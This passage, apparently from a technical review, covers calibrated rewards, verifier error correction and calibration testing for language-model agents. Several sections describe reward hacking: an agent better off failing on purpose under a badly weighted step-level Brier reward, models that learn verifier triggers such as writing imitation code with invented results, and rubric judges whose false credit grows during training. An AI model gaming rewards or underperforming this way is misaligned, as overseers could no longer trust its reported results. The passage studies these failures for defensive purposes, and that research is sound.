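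This incentive is often useful because it rewards an agent for checking its work. If the agent uses the 60 percent method and, before it reports, runs a test that shows whether the method worked, its expected reward under RLCR rises from 0.36 to 0.6, even if it doesn't correct a wrong answer. The ordinary reward rises only if the check leads to a correction.

Scoring confidence at every step creates a more serious risk, which is that the agent can gain by failing on purpose. Suppose a developer adds up the Brier losses over 20 steps but gives a single reward of 1 for success. The Brier loss then has a weight of 20, above the safe limit of 1. If the chance of success stays at p throughout, an agent that reports honestly has an expected reward of p − 20p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below 0.95. An agent with a 90 percent chance of success would therefore do better to fail on purpose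 and state 0 from the first step, for a reward of 0. Averaging the Brier losses over the steps brings the weight back to 1.

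## Weighting a reward by trust in its source

The calibration rewards described so far are computed as if the outcome label Y were correct. In training, Y comes from a verifier, such as a set of tests, another model or a person, and verifiers make mistakes. A developer who knows how often a verifier errs can correct each reward in the same way they would correct a recorded success rate.

Suppose a verifier passes a share a of bad outputs and fails a share b of good ones. Let V be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A good output passes with probability 1 − b and a bad one with probability a, so the average of V is a + (1 − a − b)Y. Solving for Y gives the corrected reward:

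(V − a)/(1 − a − b).

For a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a pass gets a reward of 0.8/0.7 = 1.143 and a fail gets −0.2/0.7 = −0.286. On average, good work then earns 0.9 × 1.143 − 0.1 × 0.286 = 1 and bad work earns 0.2 × 1.143 − 0.8 × 0.286 = 0, the same as with a perfect verifier.

The developer can instead set the reward to the posterior probability that the output is good, given the verdict. If 30 percent of the agent's outputs are good, then 41 in 100 pass, and 27 of those are good, so the reward for a pass is 27/41 = 0.66. Of the 59 that fail, 3 are good, so the reward for a fail is 3/59 = 0.05. This posterior reward is a trust probability and can be calibrated, unlike the corrected reward, which goes above 1 and below 0.

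The next table applies both rules to error rates measured on real verifiers, again assuming that 30 percent of outputs are good. The rates for the two checkers of mathematics answers come from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) measured the rates for the last two verifiers, which are reward models (models trained to score outputs).

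| Verifier | a | b | Corrected, pass | Corrected, fail | Posterior, pass | Posterior, fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | 0 | 0.104 | 1.12 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Language model as judge | 0.336 | 0.162 | 1.32 | −0.67 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, mathematics | 0.020 | 0.392 | 1.67 | −0.03 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, code | 0.530 | 0.233 | 1.98 | −2.24 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

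The least reliable verifier gives the largest corrected reward for a pass but the smallest posterior reward. The corrected reward compensates for a verifier's errors with large positive and negative values, which balance out only over many outputs. If RM-Mistral-7B passes the same bad program every time, that program gets a reward of 1.98 each time, with no negative rewards to offset it.

The posterior reward has a different weakness because it depends on the agent's success rate. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a fail on a task the agent gets right 90 percent of the time gives a reward of 0.53, while a pass on a task it gets right 5 percent of the time gives only 0.19. An agent that can choose its tasks would choose the easy one. The developer also has to recompute the posterior as the agent improves.

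### Why a constant correction cancels

Many developers train agents with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which standardises the rewards from several attempts at the same task by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If three of eight attempts pass, the raw verdicts become +1.29 for each pass and −0.77 for each fail. The corrected rewards of 1.14 and −0.29 become the same two numbers, as do the posterior rewards of 0.66 and 0.05. Replacing "pass" and "fail" with two fixed numbers therefore has no effect on training, provided that the number for a pass is higher. *SetGRPO* (2026) confirmed this by shifting and rescaling the rewards of fixed groups of responses, which left the training updates unchanged.

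El Mansouri and colleagues added a second step to address this problem. They divide by an estimate of how much the true rewards vary within the group, instead of by the variation in the noisy rewards. How much this changes the size of the update depends on the task. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, noise shrinks the update to 65 percent of its proper size on a task the agent gets right 30 percent of the time, and to 45 percent on a task it gets right 95 percent of the time.

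They trained the small model Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, first with artificial errors at exactly these rates and then with real reward models. The numbers are percentages of correct answers:

| Source of the reward | No correction | Constant correction | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers with artificial errors | 75.7 | 75.4 | 77.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B reward model | 76.5 | 72.8 | 79.1 |
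| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4 | 73.1 | 75.2 |

With perfect rewards the model reached 78.4 percent. El Mansouri and colleagues take the 3.7-point drop in the second row as evidence that the constant correction does harm by itself. But by their own argument the correction should change nothing, so the drop is more likely to be chance or an implementation detail. The drop is larger than any of the gains from using both steps, although those gains are all in the same direction.

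Some versions of GRPO subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. In these versions, a constant correction multiplies every update by 1/0.7 = 1.43, which gives the reward more weight relative to the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. El Mansouri and colleagues tested this version at a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, and Llama-3.2-1B rose from 59.8 to 71.0 percent, above the 65.7 percent it reached with perfect rewards. Correcting for noise shouldn't give better results than having no noise, so part of that gain probably comes from the stronger updates. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the same pattern for reward scales that differ between tasks, which standardising cancels but subtracting only the mean does not.

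Trust changes what the agent learns from a group only if it differs between outputs in that group. Suppose a verifier passes 10 percent of ordinary bad answers but 60 percent of bad answers that open with a confident summary. Of four attempts, one ordinary answer passes, one with a summary passes, and two ordinary ones fail. Standardising the raw verdicts would give both passes +1. If 30 percent of each kind of answer is good and b is 0.1, the posterior rewards are 0.79, 0.39, 0.05 and 0.05, which standardise to +1.54, +0.23, −0.89 and −0.89, so the pass with the summary has little influence. The corrected reward would instead favour that pass, giving it 1.33 and the ordinary one 1.13.

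### Reward models that report their uncertainty

Where no test exists, developers often use a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of outputs. Some reward models output both a mean score m and an uncertainty s. Developers can get s by training several models and measuring how much they disagree, or by training one model to output a distribution of scores, as *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) does.

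The developer can then use the cautious reward m − ks, where k sets the degree of caution. With k = 1, an output scored 0.8 ± 0.3 gets a reward of 0.50 and one scored 0.7 ± 0.05 gets 0.65. The second output ranks higher whenever k is above 0.4.

The cautious reward can favour the output that is probably worse. If the errors are normal and independent, the first output is better with probability 0.63. The cautious reward is therefore biased as a forecast, like the Wilson bound on a track record. But training has a reason for caution that forecasting lacks, because it favours outputs with high scores and so selects for errors in the agent's favour. Among 16 equally good outputs, the highest score is too high by an average of 0.53 when s = 0.3, but only 0.09 when s = 0.05.

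Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how large the penalty should be. If β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, their cautious reward is

−β ln E[e^(−r/β)],

where the average E is over the reward model's distribution for the score r. For a normal distribution this equals m − s²/(2β), so doubling the uncertainty quadruples the penalty. With β = 0.15, the two outputs earn 0.50 and 0.69. A very large β gives back the mean, and a very small one gives the worst case.

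All of this depends on s being right. If some outputs also have a trusted score, they can be used to check s. When the errors are normally distributed, about 68 percent of the trusted scores should fall within m ± s, both where s is large and where it is small. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which adjusts the width of the intervals until they cover the intended share of a held-out set. The guarantee applies to outputs like those in the held-out set, and an agent in training soon produces different ones.

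Scores learned from comparisons have no natural unit, so nobody can observe an output's true score. A developer can still test the model's predictions about pairs. When the model gives the first output a 63 percent chance of being better, careful reviewers should prefer the first in about 63 percent of such pairs. If s comes from disagreement between models, it can be too small because the models may share a mistake.

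Standardising also amplifies noise in the scores. If seven of eight outputs have the same score and one is slightly higher, the higher one gets a standardised score of +2.65 whether it leads by 0.1 or by 0.001, so a tiny error becomes a strong training signal. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), leaving out the division by the standard deviation improved both the quality and the variety of a model's answers when a reward model supplied the scores.

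Evidence that uncertainty penalties prevent reward hacking is still limited. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 93.6 percent fewer incidents after reducing rewards wherever members of an ensemble or human raters disagreed. But it tested this in GridWorld, where an agent moves around a small grid, and an agent that writes text has far more ways to find errors in its reward.

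### Process reward models

A process reward model scores an attempt before it is finished. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) defines the target as the probability that a given agent will reach a correct final answer if it continues from the current point. This is a trust probability for a partial attempt. It differs from an agent's own confidence at each step mainly because a separate model estimates it.

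To get training data for a process reward model, the developer has the agent finish the same partial attempt N times and counts the K successes. Six successes in eight give an estimate of 0.75, but with a uniform prior the 95% credible interval runs from 0.40 to 0.93. The estimate also depends on which agent finishes the attempt. A stronger agent might succeed all eight times from the same point and a weaker one twice, so the model goes out of date as the agent it scores improves.

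*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that leading process reward models often overestimate the chance of success. Someone who uses such an estimate to decide how many attempts to make may therefore make too few. Reaching at least a 95 percent chance of one or more correct answers takes 5 independent attempts if each succeeds with probability 0.5, but 14 if the probability is 0.2. If the estimate is 0.5 but the true probability is 0.2, making 5 attempts gives only a 67 percent chance.

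Training an agent directly on these scores has gone badly. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1 to 31.2 percent when a process reward model supplied the final reward. Tiwari and colleagues found that rephrasing an agent's answers removed 43 percent of the reward it had gained in such training, so much of the gain had come from wording. Agrawal and colleagues avoided the problem by using the process reward model only for groups in which every attempt had failed, where GRPO otherwise learns nothing because all the rewards are equal.

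### A model's own confidence as the reward

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) trains a model without a verifier, using the model's own certainty, measured from its token probabilities, as the reward. RLCR rewards confidence only when it matches the outcome, but this reward doesn't depend on the outcome, so the model can raise it just by becoming more certain.

A model's confidence can help identify its correct answers. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) used it to choose among finished solutions to 500 mathematics problems, and it beat the other methods that needed no extra training. But training a model to be more confident can make it overconfident. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 50 percent of the time and gives the same wrong answer 30 percent of the time. On a second question, it gives the correct answer 30 percent of the time and the same wrong answer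 50 percent of the time. Rewarding confidence pushes the most common answer to each question towards 100 percent. Average accuracy rises from 40 to 50 percent, which looks like learning, but confidence rises to 100 percent and the model stops giving the right answer to the second question.

The experiments that Gupta and Joshi review are consistent with this. Zuo and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, a measure closely related to confidence. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on a small set of competition problems. When He and colleagues trained for longer on larger sets, training with every reward of this kind eventually collapsed, by roughly step 1,000 even in the most stable settings. In one of their majority-vote runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps while the reward kept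 rising.

A little outside checking helps a lot. Chen and colleagues rewarded a majority answer only if a computer-checked proof supported it. One model trained this way averaged 35.4 percent across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.6 percent when trained on the true answers.

### Verifier errors that grow during training

The corrected and posterior rewards both need a value for a, which training can change even if the verifier stays the same. Suppose a verifier passes 10 percent of ordinary bad outputs and every bad output that uses a certain trick. If one bad output in nine uses the trick, a is 0.2. If training raises that share to nine in ten, a rises to 0.91. With b = 0.1 and 30 percent of outputs good, an output that passes then has a 0.30 chance of being good, the same as before it was checked. A developer who hasn't measured a again will still give it a reward of 0.66, the posterior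 for a = 0.2.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed the case where a and b stay fixed. Under GRPO, the share of bad outputs, p, changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (1 − a − b)/σ × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. As long as a + b is below 1, bad outputs die out and errors only slow this down. Above 1, bad outputs take over.

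In practice, even random errors in rewards often leave a lasting gap in accuracy. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* added such errors to the rewards of two small Qwen models, and extra attempts per question did not close the gap. One possible reason, according to El Mansouri and colleagues, is that the penalty for moving away from the starting model makes training settle at a lower accuracy when the reward signal is weaker.

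Some models also seem to tolerate many errors in the answer key. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70 percent of the answers wrong, while Llama got worse at 50 percent. The Qwen results need caution because one Qwen model gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test from completely random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Gupta and Joshi count a Qwen model in 44 of the 46 studies that involved training.

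Errors that the agent can learn to trigger are worse. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such errors to a perfect verifier for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the verifier had no errors, their models improved from about 20 percent of answers right to about 90 percent. When it also accepted answers that were roughly right, *a* increased to nearly 1 by about step 50 and learning stalled.

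Other runs rewarded any output containing a specific word, and accuracy depended on the behaviour that came with that word. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened its answers with it and kept reasoning properly, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation code followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent in the clean run.

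The error rate before training did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues made the verifier accept wrong answers on only one side of the correct value, which halved the range it accepted. This lowered the initial a, but training went worse. Rejecting correct answers did much less damage than accepting wrong ones. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, b started near 1, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and b fell.

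Models don't always learn to exploit a flawed verifier. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model on 250 short programming tasks, once with the original tests (about three per task) and once with about a hundred different tests per task. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, but the two trained models differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks, and wrongly passed programs did not become more common over 400 steps. This is probably because each wrong program fitted only its own task, so the model had no general trick to learn. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might find one.

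With a language model as the verifier, the errors did grow. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to answer medical and science questions against lists of criteria, and compared the verifier's verdicts with those of three stronger models. They looked at the criteria that the agent had newly satisfied according to the verifier, and counted how many all three stronger models rejected:

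| Verifier | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10 percent of all medical criteria, which gave little warning of the later 65 percent. Even with the better verifier, judges who ignored the criteria and compared whole answers still preferred the untrained model, because the lists of criteria rewarded completeness and left out faults such as factual errors. Correcting for a and b can't fix this problem, since both rates are defined relative to the criteria.

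Agents may also become harder to check simply by getting better. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that verifiers miss a larger share of strong models' mistakes than of weak models' mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that a measure for one verifier rose from 0.32 to 0.83 across the models it graded.

A developer therefore has to measure *a* again during training, on the agent's current outputs. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated it once, from correct answers they had made wrong by changing numbers, which reveals little about mistakes the agent will learn later. A more direct check is to keep re-examining random samples of passed work, as with outcome labels. If a pass is supposed to mean a 0.66 chance that the work is good, then 132 in a sample of 200 should be good, give or take 13. If only 100 are, the posterior reward is out of date.

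Taking the reward from a trusted verifier at some steps also helps. Egashira and colleagues found that doing so at every tenth step prevented most of the stalling, but preventing the "python" collapse required it at every second step. In most cases the agent kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work, so the imperfect verifier passed everything and its verdicts became uninformative.

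Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models. They found none that trained agents on long tasks and measured how the verifier's errors changed.

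## Testing whether the estimates are calibrated

A trust probability can come from a track record, another agent's report, a trajectory or the agent's own statement. Whatever the source, the test is to collect new cases and compare the stated probabilities with what happened. A careless test can make a poor forecaster look calibrated or a good one look poor.

### Setting up the test

Before looking at any outcomes, the tester should write down the event, who or what will label it, the versions of the agent and the estimator, when each estimate counts, the number of cases, and the planned comparisons. Someone who makes these choices afterwards can usually find a combination that looks good. Making many comparisons can also produce good-looking results by chance. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* reports about 100 differences between runs, and if none of them were real, about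 five of the 95 percent intervals would still exclude zero. Lin and colleagues use Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. In one set of 12 comparisons, five intervals excluded zero before the correction, but only two differences remained significant after it.

The test needs tasks that nobody used to build the estimator or fit its recalibration map. They should also come from a later date than the fitting cases, because people will use the estimates on future tasks. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 60 to 80 percent halfway through the year. If the tester splits the year's tasks at random, both halves have a success rate of about 70 percent, so a map fitted on one half looks calibrated on the other. But its estimates for the next month's tasks will average about 70 percent, while the agent succeeds on 80 percent of them. If low estimates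 normally cause someone to stop or correct the agent, the tester should switch off those interventions during the test, because they change the outcomes.

Every result needs a confidence interval, which testers usually get from a bootstrap. They draw cases at random from the test set, with replacement, until they have as many as the set contains, and recompute the result. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results is the interval. Testers should draw whole trajectories, because all the estimates made during one attempt share its outcome. With 100 attempts of 30 steps each and a success rate of one half, the standard error of the success rate is 0.05. Treating the 3,000 steps as separate cases would give 0.009. If the agent attempts each task several times, testers should draw whole tasks, including all their attempts. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*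 does this for its live runs, but draws single steps for its tests on recorded attempts and acknowledges that those intervals are too narrow.

Any part of the estimator that depends on past data, such as an isotonic map, has to be refitted in every repetition. When Lin and colleagues resampled finished estimates without refitting, the interval for one recalibrated estimator's ECE ran from 0.018 to 0.076. Refitting each time widened it to 0.017 to 0.133. A simple baseline had also seemed better calibrated than the agent's stated confidence, but with refitting, the interval for the difference included zero.

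The estimates should also beat a simple forecast based on information available at the time. Before the work starts, that forecast is the base rate from earlier cases. During an attempt, a natural baseline is a forecast based on the number of steps so far. The final number of steps isn't a fair baseline, because it is unknown until the attempt ends and can reveal the outcome. In one of Lin and colleagues' tests, 77 percent of the attempts that ended after three steps succeeded, compared with 13 percent of those that reached the limit of six.

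The tester should report calibration, a proper score and AUROC together. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two forecasts of cardiovascular disease on two million British patients. The forecast that overestimated risk had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.776 against 0.771. But at the traditional threshold of 20 percent risk, it would have selected 206 in every 1,000 men for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated forecast.

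### Why a calibrated forecaster can have a high ECE

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 20 tasks a 0.9 probability of success. On average 18 will succeed, but often 17 or 19 will by chance, and the average gap between 0.9 and the observed success rate is 0.05. Gaps in other bins can't cancel this one, because ECE is computed from their absolute values. If the forecaster has 200 tasks spread evenly over ten bins, the measured ECE averages about 0.07, even though the true error is zero. With 2,000 tasks it averages about 0.02.

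This bias favours forecasters who provide less information. If someone gives all 200 tasks the base rate of 0.7, every forecast falls into one bin and the average ECE is about 0.026. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but the one who can't distinguish between tasks has a lower average ECE.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias in estimated calibration error by simulating forecasters with known calibration error. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated forecasters, and it was smaller when bins held equal numbers of cases than when they had equal widths. They also used ECE to choose a recalibration method for each of ten image classifiers. Using standard ECE led to the best method for three classifiers. This rose to seven with a version of ECE that uses the largest number of bins for which the success rate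 still rises from bin to bin.

The number of bins can change which model looks better calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that, after temperature scaling, more accurate image classifiers looked better calibrated than less accurate ones with some numbers of bins and worse with others.

Bins can also hide errors. Suppose a bin covers forecasts from 0.8 to 0.9. Half of its forecasts are 0.81, for tasks that succeed 89 percent of the time, and the other half are 0.89, for tasks that succeed 81 percent of the time. The bin's average forecast and success rate are both 0.85, so its gap is zero.

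To allow for ECE's upward bias, the tester can simulate a calibrated forecaster. The tester keeps the stated probabilities, replaces each real outcome with a random one that has the stated probability of being a success, and recomputes ECE. Repeating this a few thousand times shows whether the real ECE is larger than chance would produce. Several estimates in a trajectory share one outcome, so the simulation has to reproduce that dependence too.

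*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) measures calibration error without bins. The method fits a recalibration map on part of the data and uses it on the rest only to predict whether each estimate p is too high or too low. With Y as 1 for success and 0 for failure, it then averages p − Y for estimates the map lowers and Y − p for those it raises. If tasks at 0.9 really succeed 80 percent of the time and the map lowers them, a success counts as −0.1 and a failure as +0.9, which averages 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.10, the true error. If the estimates are calibrated, the average is zero whether the map raises or lowers them. Adjustments in the wrong direction make the result too small, so on average the method never overstates the error. Separating the lowered estimates from the raised ones also gives separate figures for overconfidence and underconfidence.

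Medical statisticians often report a calibration slope, which is the constant a from Platt scaling when fitted to the test data. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme. Van Calster and colleagues advise against the older Hosmer–Lemeshow test, as does *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*. The test groups cases arbitrarily and gives a p-value but not the size or direction of the error.

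### How many cases a test needs

For n independent cases that succeed with probability p, the observed success rate has a 95 percent margin of error of about 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). To measure the success rate of cases rated 0.9 to within three percentage points, the tester therefore needs about

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² = 384 cases.

| Stated probability | Within 5 points | Within 3 points | Within 1 point |
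|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 384 | 1,067 | 9,604 |
| 0.7 | 323 | 896 | 8,067 |
| 0.9 | 138 | 384 | 3,457 |

These numbers are for a single stated probability. If the forecaster assigns 0.9 to one task in five, collecting 384 such cases takes 1,920 tasks. Repeated attempts at the same task also provide less information than attempts at different tasks. With six attempts per task and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the approximation used earlier for overlapping reports implies that matching 384 independent cases takes 1,344 attempts at 224 tasks.

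Large errors show up in much smaller samples. Kaddour and colleagues needed only 100 tasks to show that coding agents' estimates were far too high. A user with a threshold of 0.75 can accept a margin of error of ten percentage points at an estimate of 0.9, which requires about 35 cases. Near a threshold of 0.975, a margin of one point requires about 940 cases. For rare, severe harms, the bounds from records with no failures apply, and testing requires thousands of cases.

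Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, show that testing calibration across the whole scale can be misleading when the sample is small. They simulated 100 tests of a covid-19 forecast, each with 100 patients and with outcomes drawn so that the forecast was calibrated. At a stated risk of 0.9, the estimated rate ranged from about 0.6 to 1 across tests. A common rule of thumb is to use at least 200 cases with the event and 200 without it to draw a calibration curve. For an agent that succeeds 95 percent of the time, collecting 200 failures would take about 4,000 tasks. Riley and colleagues prefer to calculate the sample size from the expected success rate, the AUROC and the spread of the forecasts, since all of these affect how precisely calibration can be estimated.

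### A small pooled error can hide a large one

An agent that states its chance of success at every step should be calibrated at each step separately, so that someone deciding at step 4 can rely on the estimate from that step. Lin and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-32B on 300 HotpotQA questions. At each of up to six steps, the agent could search for an article or give its answer, and it stated the probability that its final answer would be right. It answered 65.7 percent of the questions correctly and took 3.2 steps on average, which produced 954 estimates.

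They compared these estimates with three others: the same estimates after isotonic recalibration, the product of the agent's confidences in its steps so far, and a formula that used only the number of steps so far. The ECE here pools the estimates from all steps.

| Estimate | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| Stated probability, recalibrated | 0.028 | 0.229 | 0.588 |
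| Product of step confidences | 0.084 | 0.226 | 0.630 |
| Step count only | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |

About 63 percent of the estimates came from successful attempts, and predicting that rate every time would give a Brier score of 0.234. The agent's stated probabilities scored worse than this baseline, and the other three estimates scored only slightly better. The stated probabilities ranked attempts a little better than the step count did, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

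The signed gap at each step shows a problem that the pooled ECE hides:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that reached it | 300 | 299 | 256 | 55 | 29 | 15 |
| Mean stated probability | 0.490 | 0.634 | 0.842 | 0.624 | 0.559 | 0.453 |
| Success rate | 0.657 | 0.659 | 0.680 | 0.345 | 0.276 | 0.133 |
| Signed gap | −0.166 | −0.025 | +0.163 | +0.278 | +0.283 | +0.320 |
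| Signed gap after recalibration | −0.072 | −0.027 | +0.014 | +0.263 | +0.316 | +0.414 |

The agent was underconfident at the start and overconfident at the end. Longer attempts are more likely to fail, and the agent's confidence fell after step 3, but its success rate fell faster. Only 15 attempts reached step 6, and two of them succeeded. That is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.38, still below the agent's stated 0.453.

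Recalibration cut the pooled ECE to 0.028, close to the ideal of zero, but left the estimates for late steps as overconfident as before. The map's only input is the stated probability, so it can't correct for differences between steps. The agent stated almost the same average probability at steps 2 and 4, but succeeded 66 percent of the time at step 2 and 35 percent at step 4. A map that also used the step number could distinguish these cases if there were enough late attempts to fit it. More data alone would not help the simple map much. In a further test, recalibrating with 25 labelled attempts improved on the raw ECE about three times in four, and with 200 it almost always did, but the extra labels did not improve the ranking.

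Looking for the step with the highest ECE would not have revealed the drift in the stated probabilities. That step's ECE was 2.3 times the pooled ECE, but a simulated forecaster calibrated at every step had a median ratio of 2.2, because ECE is inflated when there are few cases. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the signed gap and the number of attempts at every step.

In a repeat of the test on the same questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of them correctly (71.7 percent) but was worse calibrated, with a pooled ECE of 0.248. It was overconfident at every step, by 0.245 in the early steps and 0.608 in the late ones, although the late figure comes from only 13 estimates. Its stated probabilities still ranked attempts better than the step count did. The step count was no better than chance here (AUROC 0.495) because nearly all the attempts were short.

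### When counting steps works better

The household tasks of ALFWorld gave the agents up to 50 steps. Qwen3.5-9B made 512 attempts at 134 games and succeeded in 51 percent of them. Llama-3.1-8B made 416 and succeeded in 32 percent. (Lin and colleagues discarded another 96 of Llama's attempts because a planning program in the environment had stalled, which may have removed some unusual cases.)

| Model | Estimate | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
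|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Stated probability | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Stated probability, recalibrated | 0.008 | 0.196 | 0.549 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Product of step confidences | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Step count only | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stated probability | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stated probability, recalibrated | <0.001 | 0.098 | 0.498 |
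| Llama-3.1-8B | Product of step confidences | 0.093 | 0.109 | 0.662 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Step count only | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

The step count did better than the stated probability on all three measures for both models. Failures again lasted longer than successes, so the number of steps so far helped predict the outcome. Qwen averaged 16 steps on the easiest kind of task and succeeded 97 percent of the time, while on the hardest it averaged 46 steps and succeeded 13.5 percent of the time. Llama's recalibrated estimates had the lowest ECE in the table, but they are the nearly constant and uninformative forecast described earlier.

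The drift towards overconfidence was larger than on HotpotQA. Between the first ten steps and the last ten, the signed gap went from −0.117 to +0.420 for Qwen and from +0.301 to +0.832 for Llama. Qwen's confidence in its individual steps was instead too low throughout, by 0.225 early and 0.311 late. A tester therefore can't infer the calibration of one kind of confidence from the other. These step outcomes also showed why step confidences can't simply be multiplied.

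An AUROC pooled over steps can mislead, as in Hathidara's runs, because it also reflects differences between steps, and the step count can't rank two attempts that are both at step 10. Pooling may partly explain Llama's AUROC of 0.293. Llama's average stated probability must have been at least 0.83 in the last ten steps, up from roughly 0.6 in the first ten, even though success had become less likely. That alone would push a pooled AUROC below 0.5, even if the stated probabilities ranked attempts correctly within each step. Testers should therefore also compute AUROC among attempts at the same step, just as Hathidara compared attempts at the same task.

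The long attempts came from small models, and the frontier model attempted only short tasks, so these results don't show how well a frontier agent judges its progress on work that takes hours.

### How finely calibration must hold

Cases can be divided by type of task as well as by step. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 coding tasks a 0.9 probability of success, and 90 succeed. Of the 80 routine fixes, 76 succeed (95 percent), but only 14 of the 20 database migrations do (70 percent). If a check costs $5 and an error costs $40, the threshold for accepting work unchecked is 0.875, so a user who relies on the forecasts accepts everything and loses $400. Someone who knew the two success rates would accept the fixes and check the migrations, at a total cost of $260.

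Van Calster and colleagues describe four levels of calibration. The first requires the average forecast to match the overall event rate. The second also requires that the forecasts are neither too extreme nor too moderate. The third is ordinary calibration, as defined earlier. The fourth, which they call utopian, requires the forecast to match the event rate for every combination of features.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, lies between the third and fourth levels. The tester chooses a collection of groups, which may overlap, and requires that

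Pr(Y = 1 | p, group) = p

for every group and every stated probability, within some tolerance. One way to achieve this is to find a group and probability level with a large gap, move those forecasts to the observed success rate, and repeat until no large gap remains. Each correction to a share w of the cases with a gap of g lowers the Brier score by wg². Moving the migrations from 0.9 to 0.7 lowers it by 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008. Since the score can't fall below zero, the process must end.

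Testing calibration within groups takes a lot of data. Ten groups and ten probability levels make 100 cells, which would need 38,400 cases at 384 per cell if the groups didn't overlap. At the usual 95 percent level, about five of those cells would seem miscalibrated by chance even if all were calibrated. It makes sense to test only groups where an error would change a decision, and to start with high-stakes tasks, where overconfidence does the most harm. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) likewise starts with groups chosen in advance and adds others that suit the application.

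Calibration can also fail for particular agents. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested a predictor that monitors a coding agent and stops the attempt once the estimated probability of success or failure reaches 95 percent. Cao used 4,989 attempts by ten models at 500 tasks and applied the predictor to models it hadn't been fitted on. Calibration did not differ widely between agents, but the predictor persistently overestimated GPT-5-mini's chance of success, by a median of 0.14, and underestimated Claude Opus 4.6's, by 0.11, even after a correction for each agent's overall success rate.

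Cao had set criteria in advance for a second benchmark, and neither error met them. For GPT-5-mini, the predictor never became confident enough of success to stop an attempt, so the error could not be measured. Those agents may therefore show the errors only on the first benchmark. A user adding a new agent would still do well to check it separately.

### A test for errors in unlisted groups

Tests that check only groups listed in advance can miss errors in groups nobody thought to list. *I-trustworthy Models* (Vashistha and Farahi, 2025) proposes a test that looks for errors anywhere in a set of features. Vashistha and Farahi had argued in earlier work that a model can be trustworthy for yes-or-no decisions without being calibrated. The 2025 paper concludes that inference, which means using a model's probabilities to estimate facts about a population, requires more than ordinary calibration.

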